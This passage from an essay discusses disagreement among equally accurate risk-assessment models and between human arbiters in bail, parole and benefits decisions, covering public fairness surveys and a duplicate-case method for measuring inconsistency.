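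Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both lay people and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. A prison service might therefore ask for stronger reasons when staff raise a score than when they lower one. But lowering a score does not always help the prisoner. According to press reports that Singh and Castillo cite, staff in Catalonia reduced some high RisCanvi scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original scores to oppose parole. A later decision-maker who can return to the original score effectively arbitrates the case again.

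The number of disputed cases is a practical obstacle to human review. With random forests and a minimum self-consistency of 75%, Cooper and colleagues' method would have set aside almost half the COMPAS cases. A court that sent half its cases to reviewers would save little work, and the reviewers would have less time for each one. Averaging several models first usually leaves fewer cases in dispute, but leads to somewhat more errors in the cases that the models decide.

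### What people consider fair

Members of the public strongly prefer a human decision, at least in principle. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 358 American adults. Participants were told that two equally good models can disagree, then chose between pairs of ways to settle the disagreement. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one and a random decision in 27.9%. They also disliked simply using the original model. The preference for an expert was stronger when the stakes were high.

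Some philosophers defend random decisions as fair, particularly when there is not enough of something for everyone who deserves it. Respondents may have expected an expert to examine their case and find the right answer, which a lottery does not attempt. They might have favoured the expert less if they had learnt that two experts might give opposite answers. The survey covered eight situations, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades, but none from criminal justice, where people might be more concerned about a judge's prejudice or about public safety.

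People who learned that equally good models disagree did not significantly change their view of how fair a system was overall. They became slightly more doubtful about its decisions but slightly more willing to accept its use. People may therefore tolerate some variation if they trust how an organisation handles it. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people might even accept a single model, despite the disagreement, if the developer justified choosing it.

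One view is that two arbiters may reasonably reach different decisions as long as each gives reasons. One judge may care more about a defendant's missed court date and another about the defendant's new job, and the law may permit both decisions. Reasons also let a defendant point out mistakes, such as a missed date that was really a clerical error, which would be impossible if the judge had decided by coin toss.

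But giving a reason does not always justify treating similar cases differently. People can find a plausible reason afterward for a decision that had some other cause, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when they repeated the agent's arguments as their own. A better test is whether the arbiter applies the same reason to similar cases. If a judge demands bail from one defendant for having no fixed address but not from another in the same circumstances, the lack of an address does not explain the difference.

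### How duplicate cases could measure the problem

An organisation can measure how often its arbiters decide identical cases differently by copying a random sample of disputed cases and changing names and other details that an arbiter might remember. After a few months, it would put two copies of each case into the normal workload, one for the original arbiter and one for a different arbiter. The copies must include the whole file, because the original arbiter may have relied on a fact that the models never received.

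The share of cases that the original arbiter decides differently estimates 2(*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*), averaged over the sample. The share that the other arbiter decides differently estimates 2*m*(1 − *m*). Half the difference between the two shares estimates *v*. The organisation would then know whether to work on its evidence or on agreement between its staff.

The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a copy is decided differently from the original 34% of the time when it goes to the same arbiter and 42% of the time when it goes to a different one, as in the office where half the arbiters side with A 90% of the time and half do so 50% of the time. With 200 copies of each kind, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about nine or ten points, too wide to show that the difference was real. With 1,000 copies of each kind, it would be about four points. Spread over four years,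 the extra 2,000 decisions would add 10% to the workload of an office that handles 5,000 disputes a year.

Researchers can also give arbiters altered copies of a case file. Swapping which system gave which answer would show whether arbiters favour one of the systems. Changing only the defendant's apparent race would show whether race affects how arbiters treat the same facts. Records of real decisions, such as Kentucky's, cannot fully separate that effect from other differences between cases. The altered detail has to be believable and consistent with the rest of the file.

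Courts could not hold two real bail hearings for one defendant, so judges would have to decide from written files as an exercise. They would not see the defendant and would know that nobody was going to jail, so their decisions might be more or less consistent than usual. An office that reviews documents, such as a benefits agency, could get a more realistic result by hiding copies of the same case file in its ordinary work.

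Measuring accuracy requires following people up after the decision, which duplicates do not do. In bail cases, even a follow-up gives only part of the answer, because a court can see whether the people it released came back for trial but not what the people it detained would have done.
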